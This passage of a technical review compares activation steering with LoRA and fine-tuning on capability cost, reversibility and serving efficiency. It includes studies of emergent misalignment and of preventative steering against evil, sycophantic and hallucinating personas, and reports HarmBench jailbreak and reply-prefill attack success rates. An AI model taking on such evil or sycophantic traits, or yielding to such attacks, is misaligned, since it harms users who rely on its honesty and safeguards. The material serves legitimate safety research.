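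Later work has raised the scores of both steering and LoRA. Heyman and Vandeputte report that their method A-PSR, which steers at every layer with a strength that varies from token to token, beat prompting and several LoRA variants on both layer-20 sets. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained a "shift adapter", which shifts the model's activations, and a rank-8 LoRA for all 500 concepts on the 2B model, choosing the learning rate for each concept from the results on the other 499. LoRA scored 0.914 and the shift adapter 0.867, a small but statistically significant lead for LoRA (95% interval 0.021 to 0.072).

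LoRA's score of 0.914 is over 40% higher than its best score on the 2B model in the original benchmark. The cause of the increase is uncertain because the two setups differ in more than the learning rate, but the early AxBench figures clearly understated how well both LoRA and trained vectors can perform. The trained vectors' early scores were near zero.

### A near tie between LoRA and a strong steering method

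Yang and colleagues report the parts of the score separately, so near ties are visible. Their table for the 2B model covers 50 text concepts. The gain is how much the concept score rises over the unsteered model, and the losses are how much relevance and fluency fall, each on a scale of 2 points. The last column repeats the first measure on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain in other languages |
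|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 1.09 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 1.34 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Vector trained with SFT | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Vector from differences | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

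FLAS is a steering method in which a trained network moves the activations according to a description of the concept. In English, it came within 0.02 of LoRA's concept gain. At that nearly equal strength, FLAS lost more than twice as much relevance and about five times as much fluency as LoRA. In the other languages, LoRA kept its full effect, while FLAS lost more than half of its effect.

LoRA also did better than both trained vectors on all three English measures. It would therefore stay ahead of them if scaled down to the same concept gain, provided its losses shrank along with its effect. SKOP, by contrast, beat its adapter. A-PSR beat full fine-tuning on all three measures, although the fine-tuning figures cover 13 concepts while the others cover 50, and some concepts are harder than others. Neither steering nor weight updates came out ahead consistently across these four results.

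Matching the form of the interventions does not resolve the disagreement. Hsu and colleagues gave CLAS, the fixed vector, ReFT and LoRA the same rank and applied each at every token, but the methods still differed widely in behavioral strength.

### Equal accuracy with fewer changed answers

Matching is simpler when the target is accuracy on a test, because scoring needs no judge. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B to answer more MMLU questions correctly. In each layer, their method picks the sparse-autoencoder feature whose activity while the model writes its answer correlates best with getting the answer right. It then adds that feature's direction, scaled to the feature's average activity on correct answers. Cho et al. also fine-tuned the same model on the same 4,000 questions.

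To measure unintended changes, they compared each answer with the original model's and computed

$$\text{side effect ratio} = \frac{\text{answers that changed from right to wrong}}{\text{all changed answers}}$$

They report two counts, one of changes for the worse and one of changes for the better:

| Method | MMLU accuracy | Changes for the worse | Changes for the better | All changes | Side effect ratio |
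|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.21% | – | – | – | – |
| CorrSteer | 55.48% | 182 | 697 | 879 | 0.21 |
| CAA | 55.13% | 186 | 515 | 701 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.75% | 1,108 | 1,616 | 2,724 | 0.41 |

Steering with CorrSteer and fine-tuning reached almost the same accuracy on the target task, but fine-tuning changed three times as many answers and made six times as many correct answers wrong. CAA, a simpler steering vector, also made few correct answers wrong.

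The spoiled answers are a different kind of cost from the one at issue, however, because they come from MMLU, which was also the target task. The experiment measures interference within that task and does not show whether the fine-tuned model became worse at anything else. Fine-tuning also corrected 919 more answers than CorrSteer did. With accuracy near 50%, many of the original answers were presumably guesses, and changing a lucky guess does not destroy much knowledge.

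Steering had a second advantage that has little to do with preserving abilities, because the original model sometimes replied with something other than A, B, C or D. In one run, forcing it to choose a letter raised its accuracy to 55.39%, most of the way to CorrSteer's 56.32% in that run. Repairing an invalid reply can't make a right answer wrong, so a method that mainly repairs replies will have a low side effect ratio almost automatically. Cho and colleagues removed the features related to formatting, and CorrSteer still reached 55.12%. This weakens the objection that CorrSteer mainly repairs replies but doesn't rule it out, because a feature labeled as medical or mathematical can also make a valid letter more likely.

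The advantage shrank on other tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 30.40% to 35.32% and CorrSteer only to 30.93%, with similar side effect ratios of 0.46 for fine-tuning and 0.44 for CorrSteer. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 54.44% to 47.00% with fine-tuning and to an average of 40.34% with CorrSteer, whose results varied widely between runs. CorrSteer also had the higher side effect ratio, 0.74 against 0.65. Versions of CorrSteer that added fewer features had lower ratios, 0.57 and 0.59, and stayed within about 1.5 points of the original accuracy, but did not improve it.

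*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another close match between steering and fine-tuning, in getting models to judge an argument's logic regardless of whether its conclusion sounds plausible. On English problems, Gemma 2 9B reached 98.25 with steering and 98.78 with fine-tuning on a score that penalizes judging by plausibility. For Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning scored 3.6 points higher in English, and steering scored 0.8 points higher in other widely used languages.

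The steered models' performance on factual questions fell sharply as the coefficient rose, because the vector suppresses information about what the text means, which factual questions require. Performance on formal logic tasks often fell less. Perplexity changed little at the best settings, with coefficients around 0.4 to 0.6, and worsened clearly from 0.8. The fine-tuned and steered Gemma models are well suited to a matched comparison because their target scores already agree to within about half a point. An experimenter would need to give both models the same factual questions at those settings.

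### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Target | What it matched | Capability test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Ten AxBench concepts | Equal concept scores, by chance | Relevance and fluency | Vectors within 0.025 of weight updates where scores tie; one layer only |
| *Don't Lose Focus*, CAA and LoRA | Four behaviors | Nothing | IFBench, ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K | CAA had more effect and lower capability; undecided |
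| *Don't Lose Focus*, SKOP and LoRA | Four behaviors | No match needed | The same four | SKOP ahead on every measure, against one weak adapter |
| Wu and colleagues | 500 concepts | Nothing; best combined score | Relevance and fluency | LoRA ahead of most vectors; ReFT-r1 level or ahead in two of four settings |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | AxBench concepts | Nothing; combined score | Relevance and fluency | A-PSR ahead of LoRA variants |
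| *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* | 500 concepts | Nothing; combined score | Relevance and fluency | LoRA ahead by 0.047 |
| Yang and colleagues, FLAS and LoRA | 50 concepts | Concept gains within 0.02, by chance | Relevance and fluency | LoRA lost less than half as much relevance |
| Hsu and colleagues | 11 tasks | Rank and token positions | Target scores only | No evidence on capability cost |
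| Cho and colleagues | MMLU accuracy | Accuracy within 0.3 points | Changed answers on MMLU itself | Steering spoiled 182 answers, fine-tuning 1,108 |
| *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* | Unbiased logic | Scores within about half a point on Gemma in English | Perplexity and factual tasks as steering strength varies | Strong steering harmed factual tasks; undecided against fine-tuning |

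## Removing an unwanted trait at inference or during training

Fine-tuning can give a model an unwanted trait, such as inventing facts. A developer can subtract a steering vector for that trait whenever the finished model runs, or add the same vector during training and leave it out afterwards. In an experiment that reduced the trait to the same level with both methods, adding the vector during training harmed the model's capabilities less.

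### Persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) presents an automated way to compute a steering vector for a character trait from a short description of it. A program writes prompts that encourage the trait or its opposite, and the model answers questions under both kinds of prompt. The persona vector is the average activation on answers that show the trait minus the average on answers that don't. This is close to Contrastive Activation Addition, except that the averages cover whole written answers instead of a single answer letter. The main traits tested were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

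Anthropic also built training sets that instill these traits, sometimes indirectly. One contains wrong answers to math problems, but models trained on it also gave evil and sycophantic replies and made things up. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in general.

With a persona vector v and a positive coefficient c, there are two ways to counter the trait:

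- Inference-time steering fine-tunes the model normally, then replaces each activation h with h − cv whenever the model runs.
- Preventative steering replaces h with h + cv during fine-tuning, then removes the vector, so the finished model runs without any steering.

### Why adding a trait can keep it out of the weights

Adding an "evil" vector to a model during training is meant to stop the model from becoming evil. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine and explains that the vector already supplies the personality change that training on the data would otherwise produce, so the weights no longer need to supply it.

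As a simplified example, suppose the training data fit best when activations lie 3 units further along v. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce all 3 units. If the vector supplies 2 units during training, the weights need to supply only 1, which remains after the vector is removed. If the vector supplies 5, training pushes the weights 2 units the other way, and after the vector is removed, the model shows less of the trait than it did before training.

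In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this account on Qwen2.5-7B with training data full of malicious advice. They measured the cosine between the evil vector and the direction in which training would move the activations. It was 0.012 without steering, so training pushed towards evil, and −0.021 with the vector added at a coefficient of 2, so training pushed away from evil. Both numbers are small because activations have thousands of dimensions. A random vector of the same length didn't reverse the push towards evil and hardly protected the model.

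Another experiment changed the gradient directly, without steering. Forcing the gradient's component along the evil vector to point away from evil gave an evil score of 0.5 out of 100 after one pass through the data, compared with 90.0 normally. Forcing it to point towards evil gave a score of 97.7, even when the training data was harmless. But deleting the component left the score at 89.6, so the model can also acquire the trait without that component. Deleting it during preventative steering weakened the protection but did not eliminate it.

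The vaccine account also implies that the added vector makes the training data easier to predict. That held only up to a coefficient of about 1, and the fit was best at 0.75. At 2 the vector made the predictions worse, yet the protection kept improving. The evil score after training was 63.3 at a coefficient of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. At these higher coefficients the vector seems to work by overshooting, as in the example with 5 units. But the example is too simple, because it predicts almost no evil at the coefficient where the vector fits the data best, whereas the model trained at a coefficient of 1 was still quite evil.

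Subtracting the vector during training should have the opposite effect and strengthen the trait, because the weights then have to compensate for the subtraction. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found this when they fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice. Without steering, 24.2% of its replies to general questions were coherent and misaligned. Steering away from the misaligned persona during training raised this to 49.7%, averaged over three runs, while random vectors of the same length gave 15.5% to 19.4%.

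### Learning new facts without more hallucination

Some of the persona vectors researchers later tested both methods on a less sinister problem, which is that teaching a model new facts may also make it more willing to state things it doesn't know. A true fact that the model has never seen resembles an invented one, because the model would not have stated either before training.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) gives independent evidence of such a side effect. As a model learned unfamiliar facts, its accuracy on facts held out of training fell by about 15 percentage points. It stayed stable when the experimenters left the unfamiliar facts out of the training data.

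For the comparison, "Persona Vectors" fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, beyond the model's training cutoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the facts, and the paper turned each one into 20 short question-and-answer conversations for training. It tested whether the model had learned a fact by asking about it in new words. It measured hallucination by sampling ten replies to each of 20 questions and having a language model rate them from 0 to 100. It applied both kinds of steering at every layer and tried a range of coefficients.

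| Model | Coefficient | Hallucination score | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | about 20 | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned, no steering | 0 | higher | 93% |
| Fine-tuned, inference-time steering | 2.0 | about 20 | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with preventative steering | 1.25 | about 20 | 79% |

(The original model got some facts right because they followed from earlier events.)

The last two rows form a matched comparison because both models hallucinate about as much as the original. Fine-tuning had added 87 points of accuracy on the new facts. Preventative steering kept 73 of those points, and inference-time steering kept 31. Inference-time steering also reduced MMLU accuracy substantially, while preventative steering preserved it at all the coefficients tested.

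MMLU is the better measure of capability loss here, because the developer wanted the model to learn the new facts. Both models trained on the same facts, so the experiment compares correcting hallucination in the activations at run time with correcting it in the weights. Correcting the activations did more damage, contrary to the usual argument that steering is less harmful because it leaves the weights unchanged.

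The arithmetic with units along v can't explain this, because subtracting 2 units from a shift of 3 also leaves 1. A likely reason, which the experiment did not test, is that training can adapt the rest of the model to the vector. When the vector is present from the start, the weights can store the new facts in a way that relies less on the hallucination direction. After ordinary training, recalling the facts may depend partly on that direction, so subtracting the vector would suppress true answers along with invented ones. The subtraction also affects every MMLU question.

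The 42-point gap on 1,000 facts is far too large to be sampling error, but it was measured on one model, with one set of facts and one method of steering at inference. SKOP reduced capability much less than ordinary steering did at nearly the same truthfulness, so a more carefully constructed steering vector might have narrowed the gap.

Hallucination was also easier to prevent in the new-facts experiment than when the training data are full of invented claims. With such data, Grant and colleagues used preventative steering at one layer with a coefficient of 2, which reduced the same model's hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. The new-facts data encouraged hallucination only indirectly, and steering at every layer may also have helped.

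### A disputed fall in MMLU

Anthropic reported in its original announcement that preventative steering did little or no harm to the models' abilities, as measured by MMLU scores. A reader questioned this, pointing out that in the plot for the evil trait, a coefficient of 1.0 lowered the evil score from about 90% to 50% but also lowered MMLU from about 58% to 50%.

The reader quoted the sentence about preventative steering without saying which plot the numbers came from, and the announcement has a separate set of plots for each method. The numbers probably come from the inference-time plots. Anthropic warns in the caption for those plots that steering can degrade general capabilities, and points to the MMLU line, but describes capabilities as better preserved in the caption for preventative steering. If so, the 8-point loss came from inference-time steering and was wrongly attributed to preventative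 steering in the objection. If the numbers come from the preventative plots, the loss contradicts the claim, at least for that trait.

The team also tested preventative steering on harmless data by training a model on correct medical advice while applying the evil vector at a coefficient of 3.0. This coefficient was high enough to remove all the evil that a flawed version of the same data produced. The model scored 72.3 on MMLU with preventative steering and 68.8 without it, compared with 72.4 for the original model. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% in both fine-tuned models, so the steered model had not kept its MMLU score simply by failing to learn from the data.

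This supports the claim that adding the vector during training does little harm, but doesn't settle the dispute about the plot. Correct medical advice doesn't make a model evil, so there was no evil to remove and no behavioral strength to match. The team called these experiments preliminary. MMLU scores again changed only negligibly in a later test on harmless data with all three vectors.

### What preventative steering can stop a model from learning

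MMLU doesn't measure whether the vector also blocks things the developer wants the model to learn. Grant and colleagues tested this by rewriting the malicious training replies in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective method should not block. Without steering, 99.4% of the trained model's text was in capitals. At a coefficient of 2, preventative steering lowered the evil score from 91.9 to 37.5 but also reduced the share of text in capitals to 50.8%. At coefficients of 3 and above, it nearly eliminated the evil trait but also blocked the capitals.

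Performance on useful tasks has often held up better. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on harmful legal, medical and security advice. Preventative steering with an evil vector reduced misaligned replies to general questions by an average of 96.6%. In separate runs on harmless data, steering didn't stop the model from learning arithmetic with swapped operators. Accuracy on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, was 48.8% with the vector and 41.6% without it.

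The same technique failed badly in reinforcement learning. Without the evil vector, training raised a smaller Qwen model's score on math problems from 66.33% to 90.66%. With the vector added during training, the model reached only 66.00% at a coefficient of 1 and fell to 38.33% at 5. The model was learning from answers it had written with the vector added, which were probably poor training data for a model that would run without it. The advantage in the new-facts experiment, which used supervised training, may therefore not carry over to reinforcement learning.

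An adapter can also replace the steering vector. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter on the unwanted trait alone, froze it, attached it while they trained a second adapter on the real data, and then discarded the frozen one. Averaged over nine experiments, this suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than preventative steering did but preserved less of the wanted behavior. A version that learned how strongly to apply the frozen adapter to each token preserved about as much wanted behavior as preventative steering and still suppressed unwanted traits more strongly. The confidence intervals are wide, so the ranking is tentative, but the protection doesn't seem to depend on using a vector. In all these methods, an added component supplies the trait during training and the developer then removes it.

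### The November 2026 audit

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, looked for harm that MMLU would not detect. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that encouraged either sycophancy or hallucination, and compared ordinary fine-tuning, preventative steering and inference-time steering. They steered one layer, with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25.

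Under preventative steering, MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of coefficients, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. Safety changed much more. The table shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of attacks on a model's safeguards, succeeded without steering and at a coefficient of 3. It also shows the trait score at a coefficient of 3, which was between 89% and 100% without steering.

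| Trait | Model | Trait score | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination | Llama 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

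The hallucination vector made the models much harder to attack but left most of the hallucination in place. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector mostly undid damage from the training data, which seem to have weakened refusals on their own. The models may also have begun to refuse harmless requests, but the researchers tested only unsafe ones.

For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results in every model. In the larger Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench didn't change, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who checked only MMLU, coherence and HarmBench would have missed the increase.

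The audit doesn't show which method reduces capability less at equal behavioral strength. Tang and colleagues applied inference-time steering to the original models instead of the fine-tuned ones, so trait scores were 4% to 34% before steering. They measured MMLU only for preventative steering and ran each setting once. Subtracting the vector brought the trait score below 6% in every model, and coherence stayed above 89% except in Llama with the hallucination vector, where it fell to 40%.

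A developer who finds a side effect like the one on XSTest after preventative steering can't turn the coefficient down, because the finished model no longer contains the vector. To try another coefficient, the developer has to fine-tune the original model again, which requires its weights and the training data. This can be quick for a small model. Grant and colleagues trained one on 4,681 examples in about 15 minutes on one GPU. With inference-time steering, the developer can change the coefficient between replies.

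## Undoing the change: steering per request, detachable adapters and permanent fine-tuning

Steering is supposed to be easier to undo than a weight change, as well as less damaging. Ostermann and colleagues define reversibility as how far a developer can undo or adjust a change without lasting side effects. They consider it mostly trivial to assess. But a developer who wants to undo a change may want any of four things:

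- to restore the original weights exactly
- to switch the change off for one request while other users keep it
- to make the change stronger or weaker without training again
- to stop partway through a conversation, so that later replies show no trace of the change

The answer depends on how the developer stores the change:

| Form of the change | Restore the weights | Switch off for one request | Adjust the strength | Stop mid-conversation |
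|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added at run time | Nothing to restore | Yes | Change the coefficient | Stop adding it, rebuild the cache |
| Vector folded into the weights | Reload the original | Needs a second copy | Edit the weights again | Switch copies, rebuild the cache |
| Separate LoRA | Nothing to restore | Yes | Multiply BA by a number | Detach it, rebuild the cache |
| Merged LoRA | Reload the original | Needs a second copy | Merge again at another scale | Switch copies, rebuild the cache |
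| Full fine-tuning | Reload the original | Needs a second copy | Mix with the original weights, or retrain | Switch copies, rebuild the cache |

A separate LoRA is as reversible as a runtime vector in every column of the table. Merging the LoRA into the weights loses most of that reversibility, as does folding a vector into them, for example by adding it to a bias. Reversibility therefore depends more on whether the change stays separate from the weights than on whether it began as a vector or as training.

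### Keeping the original

An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so a steering vector stored at two bytes per entry takes about 8 kilobytes.

A rank-16 LoRA adapter on the query and key projections of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 14 megabytes, while a full copy of the model takes about 16 gigabytes. In each layer, the query matrix is 4,096 × 4,096, so its adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters. The key matrix is 1,024 × 4,096, so its adapter has 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920. Over 32 layers, that makes 6.8 million parameters.

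A single steering vector, adapter or fully fine-tuned copy of the model fits on an ordinary laptop. The difference in size matters to a company that wants a thousand versions, which would take 8 megabytes as vectors, 14 gigabytes as adapters and 16 terabytes as full copies.

Full fine-tuning can also be undone if the developer saved the original checkpoint, the file of weights from before training. Reloading it restores every weight exactly, along with any abilities the model lost during training. The change is permanent only for someone who has just the fine-tuned copy, such as a user who downloaded it after the developer withdrew the original.

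### Why subtracting an adapter may not restore the weights

A developer who merged an adapter and lost the original checkpoint can try to recover W by subtracting BA from the merged weights, W + BA. This works in exact arithmetic, but models usually store weights in a format such as bfloat16, which keeps only two to three significant digits. The numbers bfloat16 can represent are about 0.008 apart just above 1 and about 0.004 apart just below it.

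Suppose a weight is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.003. The computer rounds the sum, 1.003, to 1.0 because the next number it can store is further away, so the adapter's change is lost. Subtracting 0.003 to remove the adapter then gives 0.997, which rounds to about 0.996. The weight is now off by about 0.004, more than the 0.003 the adapter was meant to add.

Each such error is small relative to the weight, so a single merge and subtraction may not noticeably affect the model. A server that swaps many adapters in and out this way could accumulate errors, but it can avoid this by keeping the original file and reloading the weights from it.

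Some edits can't be subtracted even in exact arithmetic. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, fold steering into the matrices that write to the residual stream. With a direction d of length 1 and a strength a, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + a\,d\,d^\top W$$

This edit multiplies the layer's existing output along d by 1 + a, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds a constant. If the layer writes 4 units along d for some input, a = 0.5 changes that to 6, and a = −0.5 changes it to 2. Someone who knows d and a can reverse either edit by rescaling. But a = −1 leaves 0 units for every input, so restoring the original layer requires the checkpoint or a saved record of the deleted part.

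### Stopping partway through a conversation

Setting the coefficient to zero stops the vector from entering new activations but doesn't remove it from the keys and values already in the attention cache.

Suppose a developer steers a model towards sycophancy for one reply, then switches the steering vector off. The model processes the user's next question without the vector, but the question's tokens still attend to keys and values that the vector altered during the first reply.

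The effect can be strong, and the method in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* relies on it entirely. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train vectors to act only on the prompt, which is useful only because the effect carries over into the reply.

Deleting the cache entries of the steered reply isn't enough either. *KVEraser* (2026), which presents a method for removing a passage from a model's cache, identifies two ways the passage can affect later tokens. Those tokens can attend to the passage's own entries, or to the entries of tokens that followed it, which the model computed while the passage was still in its context. In the diet example, the entries for the user's second question are of the second kind.

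The server therefore has to discard the cache from the first steered token onwards and recompute it without the vector. Recomputing a cache is routine. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) do it in *Punica* to move a conversation from one GPU to another, with the new GPU processing the prompt and all the text so far in a single pass. They found this as fast as copying the cache in most cases.

Even after that, the model's praise for the diet remains in the context and may lead it to write more of the same. To remove this influence too, the developer has to delete or regenerate the steered reply. The same applies to an adapter or a fine-tuned model, because they also leave altered keys, values and text behind.

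### Serving different adapters and vectors in one batch

Turning a change on or off for each request is practical only if the server can still process many requests together in a batch. The server must read all the model's weights from memory to produce a token, but it can read them once for the whole batch. Punica reports that increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 raised the time per token only from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts, and from 17 to 34 milliseconds for longer ones.

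Merged adapters forfeit this saving, because each merged model has different weights. Hu and colleagues suggested subtracting one adapter and adding the next, but then requests for different adapters have to wait for each other. If the adapters stay separate, the output for request i with adapter k is

$$h_i = W x_i + B_k A_k x_i$$

Wx takes most of the computation, but it uses the same matrix for every request, so the server can compute it for the whole batch and then add each request's own small term.

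Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) used this in *S-LoRA* to serve thousands of adapters from a single GPU. They kept all the adapters in main memory and copied to the GPU only those the current batch needed. Throughput was up to four times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models, which had basic LoRA support at the time.

Punica reached 12 times the throughput of the serving systems it was compared with and added 2 milliseconds per token. Loading an adapter also took about 2 milliseconds. A text generation step took around 30 milliseconds, so the server could load an adapter while it worked on other requests.

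To steer request i, the server adds the scaled steering vector c_i v_i to that request's activations. The arithmetic is trivial, but the server has to track which activations belong to which request. *vLLM-Lens*, a plug-in for researchers, looks up where each request's tokens begin and end in the batch and adds the vector only to those tokens' activations.

Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *vLLM Hook v1* that, as of November 2026, vLLM itself still didn't let users alter activations. Their plug-in lets each request override the steering vector, layers and coefficient. They describe the slowdown as small but give no figure for steering.

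In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured how much steering reduces throughput. They built a steering system on vLLM and tested it on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using steering vectors of zeros so that the replies stayed the same length. The table shows how much throughput fell when the server handled requests in batches.

| Steering | Replies up to 128 tokens | Replies up to 2,048 tokens |
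|---|---|---|
| One vector, one layer | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| One vector at all 28 layers | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all 28 layers | 18.9% | 9.4% |

When requests ran one at a time, steering all the layers slowed short replies by 21% and long ones by 16%. Steering 28 layers was only slightly slower than steering one, so most of the slowdown in the batches must come from the bookkeeping. For comparison, *On representation steering* calculates that even a rank-8 adapter at one layer of a 7-billion-weight model adds only about 0.003% to the arithmetic.

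These results don't show whether vectors or adapters are faster to serve. Punica's 2 milliseconds are about 7% of a 30-millisecond step, which is within the range of the EasySteer results, but the two systems ran different models on different hardware.

### How switching lowers the average loss

If only some requests need the target behavior, a classifier can pick them out and the server can leave the rest alone. Let L be the capability loss while the change is active, p the share of requests that need it, t the share of those that the classifier detects, and f the share of other requests that it flags by mistake. The average loss is then

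$$L\,\big[\,p\,t + (1-p)\,f\,\big]$$

Suppose the change lowers capability scores by 6 points when active, 5% of requests need it, and the classifier detects 90% of those requests but wrongly flags 2% of the others. The change is then active on 6.4% of all requests, made up of 4.5% that need it and 1.9% that don't. The average loss is about 0.38 points, compared with 6 if the change were always active.

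Most of this saving comes from how few requests need the behavior. If half of all requests needed it, the average loss would be about 2.8 points. Switching also weakens the behavior, because the classifier misses 10% of the requests that need it. When the change is active, the loss is still 6 points.

A LoRA adapter kept separate from the base weights benefits equally from switching. If an adapter lowered the score by 4 points when active, the same classifier would reduce its average loss to about 0.26. Switching multiplies both methods' losses by 0.064, so whichever method loses less when active also loses less on average. Even a fully fine-tuned model can benefit if the server sends the flagged requests to it and the others to the original, though this takes another 16 gigabytes of memory. Comparing switched steering with an adapter that is always on would therefore wrongly attribute the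 benefit of switching to steering.

### KL-then-steer

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, tested switching alongside another way to reduce the loss. Their method, KL-then-steer, first trains the model to tolerate steering. It adds random steering vectors v while the model processes ordinary requests x, and trains the weights to keep the steered output close to that of the original model:

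$$\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{steered, trained model}(x)\;\|\;\text{original model}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The developer then steers the trained model as usual. The vector still changed behavior on the prompts that called for it, although training on ordinary requests could also have made the vector ineffective.

They trained Llama 2 7B Chat this way for about 12 hours on one GPU, using a rank-128 LoRA. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a random answer, and counted how often the model picked it. They measured capability with MT-Bench, 80 conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10.

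| Steering strength | Original, picked user's answer | Original, MT-Bench | Trained, picked user's answer | Trained, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 6.53 | 68% | 6.63 |
| 1 | 41% | 6.45 | 35% | 6.61 |
| 1.5 | 28% | 6.13 | 22% | 6.24 |

By interpolation, the original model would score about 6.30 at a sycophancy rate of 35%, where the trained model scored 6.61. The gap is about the same at 28%. With only 80 conversations, a gap of 0.3 suggests a difference but doesn't establish one. The same trained model also worked with a vector against harmful requests, so one training run can serve several vectors. But the method changes the weights to reduce the capability lost to steering, so its results aren't evidence for leaving the weights alone.

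The experiments on harmful requests include a more direct comparison with LoRA. Stickland and colleagues trained an adapter on the same examples of harmless behavior that they used for the vector, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. They then tested an attack that writes the opening words of the model's reply.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92% | 6.53 |
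| Vector, medium strength | 86% | 6.05 |
| Vector, high strength | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-then-steer, high strength | 74% | 5.17 |
| LoRA adapter | 78% | 6.43 |

By interpolation, the vector would score about 5.1 on MT-Bench at the adapter's success rate of 78%. At equal strength, then, the vector lost about 1.4 points and the adapter 0.1. The gap is large, but the match in strength is rough because the attack test used only 50 requests. The ordinary conversations in the adapter's training data may also have protected its score. Stickland and colleagues concluded that steering is a useful addition to LoRA fine-tuning rather than a replacement for it.

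Two classifiers were tested for flagging which requests to steer. One was a probe, a simple linear classifier applied to the model's own activations, which takes almost no compute to run. The other was Llama Guard 2, a separate model that roughly doubled the memory needed. Steering every request at medium strength lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.53 to 6.05. Steering only flagged requests gave 6.43 with the probe and 6.53 with Llama Guard 2.

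The formula predicts both scores. MT-Bench contains no requests that need steering, so the loss there depends only on false alarms. The probe flagged 20% of the MT-Bench requests, which gives a predicted loss of 20% of 0.48, or about 0.10. Llama Guard 2 flagged none, so its predicted loss is zero.

The behavioral results were less impressive. On a set of harmful requests that included ordinary jailbreaks, 20.3% of attacks succeeded without steering and 19.3% when every request was steered. With switching, 19.6% succeeded using the probe and 20.0% using Llama Guard 2, each of which had flagged only about two-thirds of the requests. Because steering every request lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, this experiment is weak evidence of how well switching preserves a strong effect.

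### Setting the strength for each token

A classifier that judges a whole request must steer all of it or none. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, decide separately for each token and layer. Their method, DSAS, computes a number between 0 and 1 from the activation h and multiplies the steering by it. With an ordinary steering vector, this gives

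$$h' = h + \sigma(\theta\cdot h + b)\,c\,v$$

Here σ is the logistic function, and θ and b come from a linear classifier that distinguishes texts with the unwanted behavior from neutral ones. In a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, the gate takes about 8,200 operations per token per layer, which is negligible compared with the layer's own computation.

The comparison used 32 toxic sentences, 32 non-toxic sentences to steer towards and another 32 to protect from steering. Each method could raise the model's perplexity by at most 5% and lower its MMLU score by at most 3% of the original value, and was run at the strength that gave the least toxic text within those limits. LinEAS is a trained steering method that rescales and shifts each entry of the activation.

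| Model | Unsteered | CAA | CAA with DSAS | LinEAS | LinEAS with DSAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 9.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% |

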